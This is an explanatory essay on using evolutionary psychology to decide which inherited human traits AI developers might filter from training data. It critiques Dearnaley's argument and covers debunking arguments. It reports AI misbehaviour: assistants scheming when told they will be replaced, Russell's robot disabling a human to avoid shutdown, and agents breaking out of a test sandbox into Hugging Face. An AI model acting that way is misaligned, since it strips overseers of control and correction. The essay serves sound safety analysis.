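# Evolutionary psychology as a guide to which human traits AI training should filter out

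## Evolved motives and how language models learn from human text

Evolutionary psychology explains human thought and motivation as products of natural selection, the process by which inherited traits that help organisms reproduce become more common. A large language model is an AI system that learns to produce text by training on enormous quantities of it, mostly written by people. Some writers on AI safety argue that if selection gave people motives such as favouritism towards their own group, and if human writing is full of those motives, then a model trained on that writing may acquire them too. Evolutionary psychology might then help developers decide which ones to keep out. Roger Dearnaley makes a similar argument in *Why Aligning an LLM is Hard, and How to Make it Easier*, tracing a model's capability for power-seeking, deceit and greed to the human text it was trained on.

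Evolutionary psychology is a contested field. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Psychology*, many social scientists reject the field's ambition to unify the study of human behaviour and think some explanations of what people do will never reduce to biology.

### Selection acting on behaviour

*Adaptations, Exaptations, and Spandrels* (Buss, Haselton and colleagues, 1998) lists three ingredients of natural selection: variation, inheritance and selection. Individuals differ, and their offspring inherit some of the differences. Some of these inherited differences lead their bearers to leave more offspring than others do, and so become more common with each generation, without any foresight or goal guiding the process.

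Natural selection can shape behaviour because genes help to build the brains that produce it. Cosmides and Tooby (1993), in *Evolutionary Psychology*, illustrate this with dung, which carries contagious diseases. Suppose that one human ancestor found the smell attractive and another found it repellent. The first would fall ill more often, have less time and strength for finding food and mates, and on average leave fewer children. Children's neural circuits tend to resemble their parents', so after enough generations only the descendants of dung-avoiders would remain. The disgust comes from human neural circuits rather than from the dung itself, since a female dung fly, whose larvae eat dung, responds to the same smell by landing and laying her eggs.

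In this process, survival matters only as a means to reproduction. A circuit that leads mothers to risk death for their children can therefore spread, and so can a tendency to help other relatives, who carry copies of many of the same genes. *The evolutionary mismatch hypothesis* (Li, Van Vugt and Colarelli, 2018) gives the condition for this, from the biologist William Hamilton. The relative's reproductive gain (b), weighted by relatedness (r), must exceed the helper's reproductive loss (c), or rb > c. Full siblings have a relatedness of one half, so a tendency to give up the equivalent of one child for a sibling's sake will spread only if the sibling gains more than two.

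An *adaptation* is a trait that exists because it helped ancestors to reproduce. A *by-product* is a trait that selection did not favour but that came with one it did. Buss and colleagues illustrate the difference with a lightbulb. Its filament and vacuum serve its function of giving light, while its heat is a by-product of making light that way. The small bumps on its glass don't affect its function, and they correspond to chance variation, which biologists call noise. Similarly, the umbilical cord is an adaptation and the belly button is a by-product of it. Cosmides and Tooby class surfing as a by-product too, because it draws on a sense of balance that evolved for walking on two legs.

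Mental traits are harder to sort this way, and researchers have developed tests to do it. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould held that most of what interests psychologists is by-product, and named religion, reading, commerce and the practices of war as side effects of a large brain. Buss and colleagues reply that a by-product claim needs evidence as much as an adaptation claim does, since its proponent has to identify the underlying adaptation and explain why the by-product accompanies it. The dispute may matter less to someone deciding what to keep out of an AI system than to biologists, because a by-product can do as much damage as an adaptation. An *evolved disposition* is a tendency, set off by particular cues, that researchers explain as either an adaptation or a by-product of one.

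### Old motives in new surroundings

Tooby and Cosmides (2015) estimate in *The Theoretical Foundations of Evolutionary Psychology* that natural selection takes hundreds of generations to build a mental mechanism of any complexity, and they consider even the roughly ten thousand years since farming began too short. Simpler changes can happen faster. Some herding peoples, for example, evolved the ability to digest milk as adults. Human surroundings have changed a great deal, and a mechanism can keep operating long after it has stopped helping people reproduce, which researchers call evolutionary mismatch.

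The taste for sugar is the standard example. Sweetness signals calories, and *The Human Sweet Tooth* notes that it also signals safety, because sweet things are rarely poisonous. Li and colleagues describe the mechanism as a cue (a sweet taste), a decision rule (eat the sweetest things available) and an output. The output was a useful diet where the sweetest things were fruit, yams and honey, but the same rule leads to excess calories and, in time, diabetes where they are soft drinks and candy.

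Contraception has changed the consequences of sexual desire. Selection maintained the desire because it led to children often enough over a long enough time, and it persists in people who take a pill to avoid pregnancy. Li and colleagues class this as a mismatch that lowers reproduction but suits the people concerned. They also describe the opposite case, in which favouring relatives over better-qualified colleagues in a business may still spread a person's genes, but people in most modern workplaces consider it a vice. So a trait's effect on reproduction, past or present, does not settle whether it is a good trait to have.

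The evolutionary cause of a motive is distinct from what the person wants. Scott-Phillips, Dickins and West (2011), in *Evolutionary theory and the ultimate-proximate distinction in the human behavioral sciences*, separate *ultimate* explanations, which concern why a behaviour exists, from *proximate* ones, which concern how it works. The ultimate explanation of the sweet tooth is that ancestors who sought out calories left more descendants. The proximate explanation is that cake tastes good, and the person eating it need not be thinking about descendants. Tooby and Cosmides similarly conclude that organisms are "adaptation executers, not fitness pursuers". Their example is that many men will pay for sex that they hope will not lead to a child, yet sperm banks have to pay men for donations that probably will. If men were pursuing reproduction as such, they would pay sperm banks to take their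 donations.

The distinction matters for language models because human writing, whether a love letter or an account of an office feud, records what people wanted and what they did about it, but rarely the reproductive history that explains why they wanted it. A model that acquired such a tendency from this writing would have the motive's outward pattern without the evolutionary history that produced it.

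Evolved motives respond to cues, so they are not active all the time. Tooby and Cosmides observe that running is neither good nor bad for an animal in itself. Running away from a lion helps and running towards it does not, so selection can shape only the link between information and behaviour. Yong, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Mismatch, Stress, and Competition*, describe such mechanisms as "if–then" rules. Their account of disease avoidance shows how crude the cues can be. Coughing, foul smells and blemished skin trigger avoidance. Because missing a real infection does more harm than a false alarm, the mechanism is over-sensitive, and people may also recoil from harmless signs such as obesity or old age. A person can have a disposition for years without showing it until the right cue appears, and a test that leaves out the cue will miss it.

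Three candidate dispositions bear closely on how an AI system might treat people, though the evolutionary account of each remains a hypothesis.

*In-group bias* means treating members of one's own group better than others because they belong to it. Yong and colleagues suggest that disease avoidance is one source of this bias, since outsiders were more likely to carry microbes that the locals had no resistance to.

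*Status seeking* means acting to raise one's social rank, either through dominance, which relies on fear, or through prestige, which relies on respect. Buss and colleagues treat the desire to climb a hierarchy as an indirect route to reproduction, because higher rank might bring better access to mates many years later.

*Coalitional aggression* is harm that members of one group jointly do to another group or its members. Tooby and Cosmides count mobs and wars among the collective phenomena that evolved mental programs produce or exploit, a view that conflicts with Gould's.

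### How developers build a language model

Developers create a language model by training a very large network of adjustable numbers, called parameters, rather than by programming its behaviour line by line. In the first and largest stage, *pretraining*, the model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training program then computes a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 for a probability of one half and about 4.6 for a probability of one in a hundred. The program adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, and repeats this process over an enormous body of text.

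Predicting text well takes a great deal of knowledge. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) points out that predicting the worked solution to a multiplication problem requires knowing how to multiply, and that predicting the moves of many different chess games requires knowing the rules of chess. Predicting stories and conversations requires understanding the characters. The paper gives the example of a short passage completed by a model from Anthropic, the AI company where the three researchers work. In the passage, Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a senior post, unaware that he has been after the same post for months, and David writes a lukewarm reference. A good continuation depends on what each of them knows and on the rank they both want.

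Pretraining produces a *base model*, which continues documents. Given a question, it may write an answer, or it may write four more questions, as in an exam paper. A developer can make it act somewhat like an assistant by giving it a dialogue in which a helpful assistant has already answered several questions, so that another helpful answer is the most likely continuation.

To get that behaviour reliably, developers add later stages of training, together called *post-training*. In fine-tuning, they continue training on a smaller, chosen body of text, typically examples of good answers. In preference tuning, people or another AI system compare pairs of answers, and training makes the preferred kind more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own attempts at a task, a grader or an automatic check scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kind more likely. The last two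 overlap because developers often turn the comparisons into a score and use reinforcement learning to raise it.

Training produces a fairly consistent character, or *persona*, with a recognisable manner and preferences. Marks and colleagues propose that a model learns to simulate a huge number of characters in pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, the Assistant is human-like because the characters it was drawn from are human-like. When they asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of Anthropic's models, why humans crave sugar, it referred to "our ancestors" and "our bodies". As far as they know, nobody trains assistants to talk this way, or to express distress and panic, as they sometimes do. *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's plain-language summary of the theory, calls human-like behaviour the default.

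Marks and colleagues do not know how complete the theory is. They note that networks starting from random parameters have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level through reinforcement learning alone, with no human games to imitate, so goal-directed behaviour can arise without human examples. As developers put more effort into post-training, an assistant might come to compete for rank or favour its allies because training rewarded it for doing so. Anyone who attributed that behaviour to human text because it resembles human behaviour would then be wrong about the cause.

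### From producing a behaviour to being inclined to it

In an invented forum for supporters of two rival football clubs, Harbour and Vale, a Vale defender has just fouled a Harbour striker. A Harbour supporter writes that this is typical of Vale and that their fans are all... The model has to assign a probability to each possible next word. "Cheats" is more likely than "generous", so a model that gives "cheats" a higher probability receives a smaller penalty.

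Over thousands of such threads, these small gains add up to something like a theory of rival fans. The model will predict better if its parameters encode which club each writer supports and the in-group bias that leads Harbour supporters to excuse a foul by a Harbour player that they would condemn in a Vale player. It will do better still if it captures status seeking, as when regulars compete for applause with the wittiest insult, and coalitional aggression, including the point in a bad evening when somebody proposes that they all go and wait for the Vale supporters' coaches. Nobody intends to teach the model these traits, but it learns them because they appear in the threads and help it predict the next word.

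The same model has also learned from the moderator who closed the thread, from the neutral match report and from the referees' handbook. Given the opening of a match report, it will continue in that style. The quarrel has given it a *capacity* for partisan abuse, meaning that there is some context in which it will produce such abuse with high probability. A *tendency* requires a high probability of the behaviour across the situations in which people actually use the system, without anyone asking for it. A model can have a capacity without the matching tendency. Marks and colleagues note, for example, that base models can write good computer code but often write mediocre code, because mediocre code is frequently the likelier continuation.

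One of their experiments found a tendency in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that its base model lacked. They wrote a message in which a user says a coin flip will decide which of two tasks the model gets, and stopped the text just before the result. In one version, heads meant a harmless puzzle about dice and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time, and a similar lean appeared across fifty versions with different tasks and with the sides swapped. The base model typically gave each side a probability of about 50%. The experiment tested preferences between tasks, not group loyalty or rank, so it is evidence about where a tendency can come from, but not that models have any of the three human tendencies.

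A model's ability to imitate human motives is not entirely separate from its own tendencies, because the frequencies in its training text set a base model's defaults. If most human writing about rival groups takes a side, then an unprompted continuation will probably take a side too, and post-training may or may not remove the lean. A model's tendency may also depend on cues, as a person's does, and appear only when a conversation mentions two groups and assigns the model to one of them. An *inherited disposition* is a stable tendency in a model that human text in its training data caused. The ability to write a fluent quarrel between football fans is not enough to show that a model has such a disposition.

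Developers who want to remove such a trait can act at different points. In *data filtering*, they delete, mask or replace chosen text before training, so that the model has fewer quarrels to predict and, if the method works, less capacity to produce one. Fine-tuning changes the parameters of a model that has already learned from the quarrels. It makes some responses more probable and others less so, and it can alter the tendency while leaving much of the capacity in place. *Steering* adjusts the model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as it runs, without changing the data or the parameters. Developers add or subtract a pattern of activations associated with a given trait. Marks and colleagues cite work that found such patterns for malice, flattery and making up facts, and that changed the model's behaviour by adjusting them. The effect lasts only while the steering is applied.

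## The argument for filtering evolved traits, premise by premise

Roger Dearnaley argues that natural selection is the underlying reason AI systems built from human text are hard to align, meaning hard to get to act on the values people intend. He makes this argument in *Why Aligning an LLM is Hard, and How to Make it Easier* and two companion essays, *A Bitter Lesson Approach to Aligning AGI and ASI* and *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*. The argument has five premises, and a proposal to filter out evolved traits needs a sixth.

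1. Natural selection made human motives serve the individual and close relatives, so people can be allied with one another but never fully aligned.
2. Human text records how people with such motives behave.
3. A model that learns to predict this text learns power seeking, deceit and greed from it.
4. What the model learns in pretraining carries over to the assistant that developers make from it.
5. These traits are undesirable in an AI system.
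6. Developers can identify the traits and remove them at an acceptable cost.

Dearnaley does not argue for the sixth premise. He wants models to keep learning what people are like, and his remedy is to add a lot of synthetic text about selfless AI systems.

### Selfish genes and unselfish people

In Dearnaley's account, the question behind human values is "What's in it for me (and my relatives)?" People cooperate very well, but as allies who each benefit, and the alliance ends when one side stops gaining. An employer and an employee act as though each had the other's interests at heart until the employee resigns or the employer lays them off. Dearnaley worries about a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any person. People could do nothing for it that it couldn't do better itself, so if it cared about them only for what they could give, it would have no reason to keep caring.

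This account moves too quickly from why a motive evolved to what people want. Parents can love their children without thinking about descendants. In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich repeat the biologist Richard Dawkins's warning that the "selfishness" of genes is a metaphor, and that selfish genes can build altruistic individuals. They also show how little the metaphor can explain. Someone could say that cocker spaniels' genes trick breeders into copying them by producing floppy ears, but this adds nothing to the fact that breeders like floppy ears.

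Helping can also evolve between unrelated people through reciprocity, when the helper benefits in return, either from the person helped or from others. Someone who sits up all night with a sick friend may want only for the friend to get better, even if the tendency to help like this spread because friends usually reciprocate.

Dearnaley concedes in a footnote that human behaviour departs from its evolutionary incentives in the cases of contraception and junk food. He adds that the departure can't be very large, since there are now eight billion people. But the size of the population shows only that human motives have been good at producing descendants, and parents who loved their children entirely for the children's sake would have raised just as many.

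A weaker version of the premise survives these objections. People's concern for others is real, but it is stronger for family and friends than for strangers, and it often gives way when helping requires a large sacrifice. *A Bitter Lesson Approach* cites autocracies as evidence, calling each one an experiment in giving one human near-absolute power, usually with terrible results for almost everyone except the autocrat and close relatives. Autocrats are a poor sample of humanity, since people who fight their way to sole power are probably more ruthless than most. Even so, the weaker premise is enough for Dearnaley's purpose, because an AI with an ordinary person's regard for strangers and much more power than any person has had could do a great deal of harm.

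### From human text to the assistant

Few people would dispute that human writing records selfish behaviour. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that models reproduce the whole range of human behaviour, including bargaining by ultimatum, and that this is surprising only to someone who expected them to reproduce just the socially approved part. But the record is skewed, because novelists and journalists write more about betrayals than about neighbours who cooperate for years without a quarrel. They also often write about betrayal to condemn it, so a model learns the condemnation as well.

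Whether a model acquires these traits is more contentious. In 2019 Yann LeCun, who directed AI research at Facebook, and the neuroscientist Tony Zador argued in Scientific American's *Don’t Fear the Terminator* that people who fear an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. In their view, intelligence is a means of reaching goals and does not itself produce a wish for dominance. They argued that we connect the two because our ancestors were social primates among whom intelligence helped individuals gain rank, and rank helped them reproduce. As counterexamples, they cited female Asian elephants, which live in close, cooperative groups without clear dominance hierarchies, and female orangutans, which do not seek dominance. AI systems never went through natural selection, so LeCun and Zador saw no reason for them to have a survival instinct or an urge to rule.

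A language model can copy evolved behaviour from human text, even though AI systems did not evolve as animals did. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, describes the mechanism in *Foom & Doom 2*. In pretraining, observing that the next letter is "a" directly trains the model to produce "a" in that context. Human brains do not work this way. A woman who watches a man shout at a waiter does not start shouting as a result, because seeing an action and performing it are different processes in her brain. Byrnes attributes a language model's output almost entirely to the fact that people would produce the same thing in similar circumstances.

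A model that copies human behaviour gains the capacity to act selfishly, but not necessarily the tendency. In *Grounding Value Learning*, Dearnaley compares a base model to a stage that has no survival instinct or interests of its own, although the many human characters who appear on it do.

Maarten Boudry, one of the two philosophers who wrote *The Selfish Machine?*, goes further and denies that the characters' deceit counts as deception. He explains in *What Does AI Want?* that deception in biology means sending false information that benefits the sender's survival or reproduction. A moth with deceptive wing markings doesn't know what it is doing, but its genes become more common if the markings work. A language model's future doesn't depend in this way on whether it fools a user, so Boudry concludes that models only appear to deceive. He grants that a model that mimics deceptive people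 can still be worrying. That concession matters more for safety than the definition does, because a chatbot's false advice can lose a customer her savings whether or not the chatbot benefits.

Dearnaley gives two reasons to think that such behaviour survives post-training. One is jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's training. He cites a mathematical result that if a model is still capable of a behaviour, a suitable prompt can make that behaviour as likely as the attacker wants, so post-training can at best force the attacker to write a longer prompt. This shows that the capacity persists, but not that the assistant will behave badly when nobody is trying to make it do so.

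Dearnaley's other reason is more relevant. Some assistants start to scheme when told that a newer model will replace them, and he thinks this is "presumably" the base model's human-like behaviour coming through. He is right to hedge, because a model could also resist replacement for reasons unrelated to imitating people.

Developers also work against the carry-over of evolved traits. Boudry and Friederich compare AI systems to domesticated animals because humans decide which ones to build, release and discard. Breeders have made many dogs meek by preventing aggressive ones from reproducing, and the two philosophers expect developers to weed out models that show selfishness or a desire to dominate. They don't think this guarantees safety, since breeders have also produced fighting dogs and an army might want aggressive AI.

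A selfish AI that understood the selection process could hide its selfishness to pass. Boudry and Friederich reply that this is circular as an account of how selfishness arises, since the AI must already be selfish to have a reason to hide it. Their reply works against the theory they are criticising, that competition among AI systems will itself breed selfishness through natural selection. It works less well against Dearnaley, because an AI could get its initial selfishness from human text.

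### Seeking power as a means

An AI could also seek power without inheriting a drive for it. Power, resources and continued operation are useful for achieving almost any goal, so a capable system may pursue them whatever its final goal is. AI safety researchers call this *instrumental convergence*. *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* reproduces a public argument about LeCun and Zador's article. Instrumental convergence was the main subject of that argument.

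The computer scientist Stuart Russell gave the example of a robot whose only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human might switch the robot off before it finishes, and the robot has a button that disables the human. If delivering the coffee earns a reward of 1 and the probability of being switched off is p, the robot's expected reward is 1 − p if it leaves the human alone and 1 if it presses the button, so pressing is better for any p above zero. Russell stressed that the robot needs no hatred or survival instinct to reach this result, "nothing except the desire to fetch the coffee successfully".

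LeCun replied that only very foolish designers would build a powerful machine without safeguards in its objective. In the example, a penalty of k for harming the human would lower the reward for pressing to 1 − k, and the robot would leave the human alone whenever k was greater than p. Zador pointed out that attacking people is risky because they retaliate. If an attack gets the robot destroyed with probability q, the attack's expected reward is 1 − q, and it is worthwhile only if q is less than p. He compared Russell's answer to solving x + y = 4 with 642 and −638, which is correct but not what anybody would expect.

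Both replies depend on people getting the numbers right, and Russell doubted that they would. LeCun had mentioned that Facebook stopped maximising clicks several years earlier. Russell took this as proof of his point, because a company with billions of users had given a powerful system the wrong objective. Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, thought the disagreement was about whether people can deal with the gap between the objectives they specify and what they value. He suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9% chance of success, while Russell was not willing to take the remaining risk. In *Review of debate on instrumental convergence*, Alex Turner (writing as TurnTrout) argues that they all missed the question they should have been debating, which is how probable it is that seeking power is the best policy, given the objectives an AI might have, or that training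 produces power-seeking behaviour.

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, sides with Russell. He expects any smart AI to quickly develop two subgoals, staying alive and getting more control (Rogelberg, 2025, *‘Godfather of AI’ says tech companies should imbue AI models with ‘maternal instincts’*). He repeated the warning in September 2026, saying that an AI may derive subgoals that make it want to get rid of people even when no bad actor is involved (Ma, 2026, *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*).

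Readers of Boudry's essay cited a recent incident as evidence against him. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of an isolated test environment and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, concluded in its *Brief independent investigation* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the evaluation scored them. The break-in therefore looks like a means to an end, as in Russell's example. But students also break into offices to see exam papers, and the incident does not show whether the agents worked out the strategy themselves or learned it from stories about people.

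Instrumental convergence is compatible with the claim that models learn greed and deceit from text, but it limits what filtering could achieve. A model that had never read about an ambitious person might still work out that more computing power would help it finish a task. And if an AI system seeks power or a good reputation, researchers can't conclude that it inherited the motive, because both are useful for many goals. In-group bias may be a better test of inheritance. Favouring strangers who share an arbitrary label does little to advance most goals, so a model that does it is less likely to have adopted the behaviour through reasoning.

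### Evolved traits worth keeping

Few people would want an AI to have the traits on Dearnaley's list, which includes power seeking, deceit, greed, laziness and pretending to be aligned. But their evolutionary origin is not what makes them bad, since compassion, a sense of fairness and parental care probably evolved too. Dearnaley notes that researchers have documented a sense of fairness in several species of social primate, and he counts it among the human values he wants AI systems to respect.

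The clearest example is his own model of how an AI should feel about people, "grandmotherly love", which he thinks is the closest thing to true alignment between humans. Parents have to divide their resources between the children they have and the children they might still have. Under Hamilton's condition, rb > c, selection favors a grandmother helping a grandchild, to whom her relatedness is one quarter, only if the grandchild's reproductive gain is more than four times her own reproductive loss. After menopause she can have no more children, so if her help takes nothing from her other relatives, her loss is close to zero and almost any gain to the grandchild is enough. Grandmotherly love is therefore a good candidate for an adaptation, and a filter that removed every evolved trait would remove it.

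Hinton's proposal also relies on an evolved trait, but he wants developers to build it into AI systems rather than filter it out. At the same 2025 conference where he described the two subgoals, he said, "We need AI mothers rather than AI assistants", according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal's *‘They’re going to be much smarter than us’*. He reasoned that a baby's control over its mother is the only example we have of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. Rogelberg describes the aim as an AI that protects people as a mother protects her child.

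Neither kind of love would transfer easily to an AI. Mothers and grandmothers typically care much more about their own descendants than about other people's, which is a form of favouritism. An AI would have to extend that care to billions of unrelated people. EconoTimes' *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* reports that in October 2026 Hinton himself questioned whether a protective drive could last in systems that can change their own code.

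Byrnes offers a more general reason for caution. He thinks today's language models are basically fine, mainly because they imitate people. If he is right, most of what is good in an assistant's conduct comes from human text, and a developer who removed too much of that text could make the assistant worse. He worries more about future systems, in which he expects reinforcement learning to matter more and imitation less. Dearnaley partly agrees about present systems. He accepts in *A Bitter Lesson Approach* that AI systems with human-level abilities and human-like motives would probably be manageable, because police, courts and other institutions that restrain people could restrain them too. His argument becomes urgent only when an AI can outwit those institutions.

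When a commenter on *Grounding Value Learning* objected that ambition and dominance are human values too, and dangerous ones, Dearnaley agreed, but replied that "Not all of human behavior/values is the problem here". His example was the survival instinct. Most people endorse everyone's right not to be killed, especially their own, and he wants an AI to endorse that right for humans without claiming it for itself. So a single disposition may have a part worth keeping and a part worth removing, and both may appear in the same sentence of the training text.

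### Debunking evolved values

Some philosophers think that the origin of a value matters, because it can show that people have no good reason to hold the value. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, apply these *evolutionary debunking arguments* to AI. In their opening thought experiment, you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that somebody gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. The belief could still be true by coincidence, but you no longer have any justification for it, because the pill would have made you believe it either way.

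An evolutionary debunking argument combines a causal claim, that natural selection shaped a value, with an epistemic claim, that selection does not track moral truth. Its conclusion is that the value is unjustified. For in-group bias, the argument would be that people feel their own group matters more because that feeling helped their ancestors reproduce, and would have helped whether or not the group really mattered more. The feeling would therefore be no evidence that the group matters more.

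Global debunking arguments apply to all moral values at once. The philosopher Richard Joyce, for example, argues that our moral values come from an innate capacity that evolved to foster cooperation, so we can explain them without supposing that there are any moral truths. Such arguments don't help developers choose among values, because they count against compassion as much as cruelty. Local arguments apply only to some values. Dale and Saad cite de Lazari-Radek and Singer, who argue that evolution undercuts egoistic values but not universal benevolence. Dale and Saad also cite others who have tried to debunk the desire for retribution and speciesism, the view that members of one's own species matter more.

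Dale and Saad think the most obvious use of these arguments is to filter the values that developers aim for. The arguments might also affect how much weight each value gets, or whose preferences count. For example, developers who plan to align an AI with the combined preferences of many people might leave out preferences that come entirely from debunked beliefs about in-groups and out-groups.

There are good reasons not to rely on debunking arguments alone. Philosophers disagree sharply about whether any of them work, and some object that the same reasoning would undermine far too many other beliefs. The arguments also apply better to some traits than to others. In-group bias often comes with a belief that one's own side deserves better, and evidence about where that belief came from can undercut it. But a person may seek status without believing that it is worth the effort. In that case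 there may be nothing to debunk, though the habit would still be a bad one for an AI to have.

A system could also take the reasoning too far. Dale and Saad imagine developers training an AI to accept an argument against speciesism that traces speciesism to people's tribalistic tendencies. The AI might then discard other beliefs with the same source, including warranted ones about the importance of friends and family. They prefer AI systems that respond too little to debunking arguments over ones that respond too much, because a wrong change of values could be catastrophic, while an overly cautious system can be corrected later.

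They suggest dividing power among AI systems with different moral outlooks, in a parliament that can act only when most or all of its members agree. In a test they propose, but did not run, three copies of the language model GPT-4 receive fabricated evidence that evolution explains why people think premature death is bad. The copies then vote on whether to kill a human in exchange for a slightly larger budget, without knowing that the human is hypothetical. If the rules require consensus, a single vote against blocks the killing.

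### Choosing which traits to remove

Developers could choose which traits to remove by their origin, by whether a debunking argument succeeds against them, or by the effects they would have in an AI system. Origin is the worst criterion. Developers who used it would remove compassion and grandmotherly love, which evolved, but keep a dangerous tendency that an AI had developed for itself. They would also depend on explanations that are hard to test. Dearnaley admits that much of evolutionary psychology might currently consist of "plausible just-so-hypotheses", and a developer who relied on one of them would have to start again if it turned out to be wrong.

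Debunking is more discriminating, but it assesses whether people are justified in holding a value, not whether the value would be dangerous in an AI. An unjustified value may be harmless. People reasonably care about their own survival, but the same concern could be disastrous in an AI if it led the AI to resist being switched off.

The remaining option is for a developer to judge a disposition by what it does to people when an AI system has it, across the situations in which they use the system. These effects may depend on the AI's job and how much power it has. An assistant that takes its user's side in a rent negotiation is doing what the user asked, whereas one that gives worse medical advice to people from certain countries is harming them because of their group. *A Bitter Lesson Approach* allows that even a superintelligence might safely have a mild bias towards its users or owners,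 if the bias were small enough not to cause conflict with other systems, though Dearnaley doesn't know how small that would be. People will disagree about some of these effects, but they would be disagreeing about what the AI does, which they can observe.

On this criterion, evolutionary psychology can't settle which traits are bad, but it can suggest which dispositions to look for, which cues might trigger them and which other traits might accompany them. The commenter on *Grounding Value Learning* warned that anyone who reads values directly out of the field will be pushed towards tribalism, since people evolved to care about their own tribe and universal concern is a late development. The warning is an equally good reason to use the field when deciding what to test for and to avoid using it to set an AI's goals.

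The sixth premise is that developers can identify these traits and remove them without unacceptable side effects. This is an empirical question, which later sections take up, but Dale and Saad give a reason to expect difficulty. They call the idea of scrubbing an AI's information of the premises that debunking arguments need "natural but naive", because the premises would recur throughout a large dataset, nobody could be sure of having found them all, and removing them might damage the system's reasoning about other things. They were discussing the premises of philosophical arguments, not motives, but favouritism and rivalry are probably even more widespread in human writing. Experiments with real models and training data are needed to find out how much of them developers can remove and what else would be lost.

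## How evolutionary psychology identifies an evolved disposition

Using evolutionary psychology to decide what to look for in an AI system depends on the field being right about people. Its claims are hard to check because nobody observed selection shaping human motives, and motives leave no fossils. Researchers have to infer how these motives evolved from living people, other animals and what they know about ancestral life.

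### Kinds of evidence

Evolutionary psychologists generally give most weight to design, meaning a close fit between how a trait works and a problem that ancestors faced. The biologist George Williams set the standard in 1966. According to Costello, Sedlacek and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Psychology Hypotheses Are Testable and Falsifiable*, he thought biologists called traits adaptations too readily. He wanted evidence that a trait did its job reliably, economically and efficiently, with a precision that chance was unlikely to produce. The eye easily meets this standard, but common fears are less certain. Phobias of snakes and heights are more common than phobias of cars and guns, a pattern that fits ancestral dangers better than modern ones. However, someone who already knows about a trait can usually think of an ancestral problem it might have solved.

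If people in many unconnected societies share a disposition, it is unlikely to be a local custom, though they may all have learned it. In ProSocial World's *Is Evolutionary Psychology Impossible?*, the anthropologist Edward Hagen imagines a world where everyone can read and nobody remembers a time when people couldn't. Researchers there might wrongly conclude that reading was an adaptation, because it would be complex, useful and universal.

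If a trait appears early in life, that helps to rule out learning, since infants have had less time to learn. Timing isn't decisive either way, because infants learn quickly and some adaptations, such as adult teeth, appear late. Hagen's criterion is that an adaptation should develop reliably in almost everyone (or almost everyone of one sex), in any environment that isn't too different from the ancestral one.

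Parallels in other species can show that a trait is old. Birds and all the main groups of mammals have the eye-blink reflex, so humans very probably inherited it from a distant ancestor. This evidence is weaker for traits that only humans have, such as language. In Scientific American's *Four Fallacies of Pop Evolutionary Psychology*, the philosopher David Buller adds that comparisons between human populations can help, but only with traits that some populations lack. Such comparisons showed that the sickle-cell gene protects against malaria.

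Heritability seems as though it should be good evidence, but it is weak. It is the share of the variation between people that comes from genetic differences between them:

h² = V_G / V_P

Heritability is the share of a trait's variation within a population that is due to genetic variation. Almost everyone is born with ten fingers, and many people who have fewer lost them in accidents. The heritability of finger number is therefore low, even though hands develop under genetic control. Strong selection tends to lower heritability because it removes less successful genetic variants. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Tooby and Cosmides as saying that traits caused by genetic differences between people are mostly evolutionary noise. Buller objects that selection may still be acting on many human traits, so an adaptation can vary from person to person. On either view, heritability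 alone does not show whether selection favoured a trait.

No single kind of evidence is enough to identify an evolved disposition. *Evaluating Evidence of Psychological Adaptation* (Schmitt and Pilcher, 2004) proposes a framework for combining evidence from several disciplines. The most persuasive addition to that evidence is often a successful prediction that nobody would have made without the evolutionary hypothesis.

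### A worked case: sorting people by race

By the late 1990s, many psychologists believed that people automatically notice the race, sex and age of everyone they meet. Researchers had spent two decades looking for a situation in which people did not notice race and had not found one.

Kurzban, Tooby and Cosmides (2001), in *Can race be erased?*, doubted that the mind has a mechanism for noticing race. Ancestral hunter-gatherers travelled on foot and rarely moved home by more than forty miles, so they would almost never have met anyone from a population distant enough to count as another race. They did need to know who was allied with whom. The researchers proposed that sorting people by race is a by-product of an adaptation for tracking alliances, which would pick up any visible cue that predicts whose side someone is on. In a racially divided society, skin colour is such a cue. If they are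 right, people should sort less by race when it stops predicting alliances. Sorting by sex should barely change, because the researchers took it to be a separate adaptation.

They tested this with a *memory-confusion* experiment. Students saw 24 sentences from a heated argument between two basketball teams that had fought the previous season. Each sentence appeared for 8.5 seconds with a photograph of the young man who said it. There were eight speakers, two black and two white on each team. The students thought their only task was to form impressions of the speakers, but after a minute's distraction they had to match every sentence to its speaker. This is difficult, and the researchers analyzed the mistakes. Students who have mentally grouped the men by team will confuse teammates with each other more often than they confuse rivals, and the same goes for race. The researchers expressed the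 strength of each kind of sorting as an effect size, r, which is zero when people confuse members of the same group no more often than members of different groups, and has a maximum of 1.

When all the men wore identical shirts, students could work out the teams only from what the men said, and they sorted by race (r = 0.67) more than by team (0.31). When each team had its own shirt colour, sorting by team rose to 0.79 and sorting by race fell to 0.49. With a new set of faces, adding shirt colours reduced sorting by race from 0.57 to 0.15, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Less than four minutes of watching an argument was enough to weaken a habit the students had presumably had for most of their lives. When the teams mixed men and women instead of races, adding shirt colours reduced sorting by sex only from 0.91 to 0.84.

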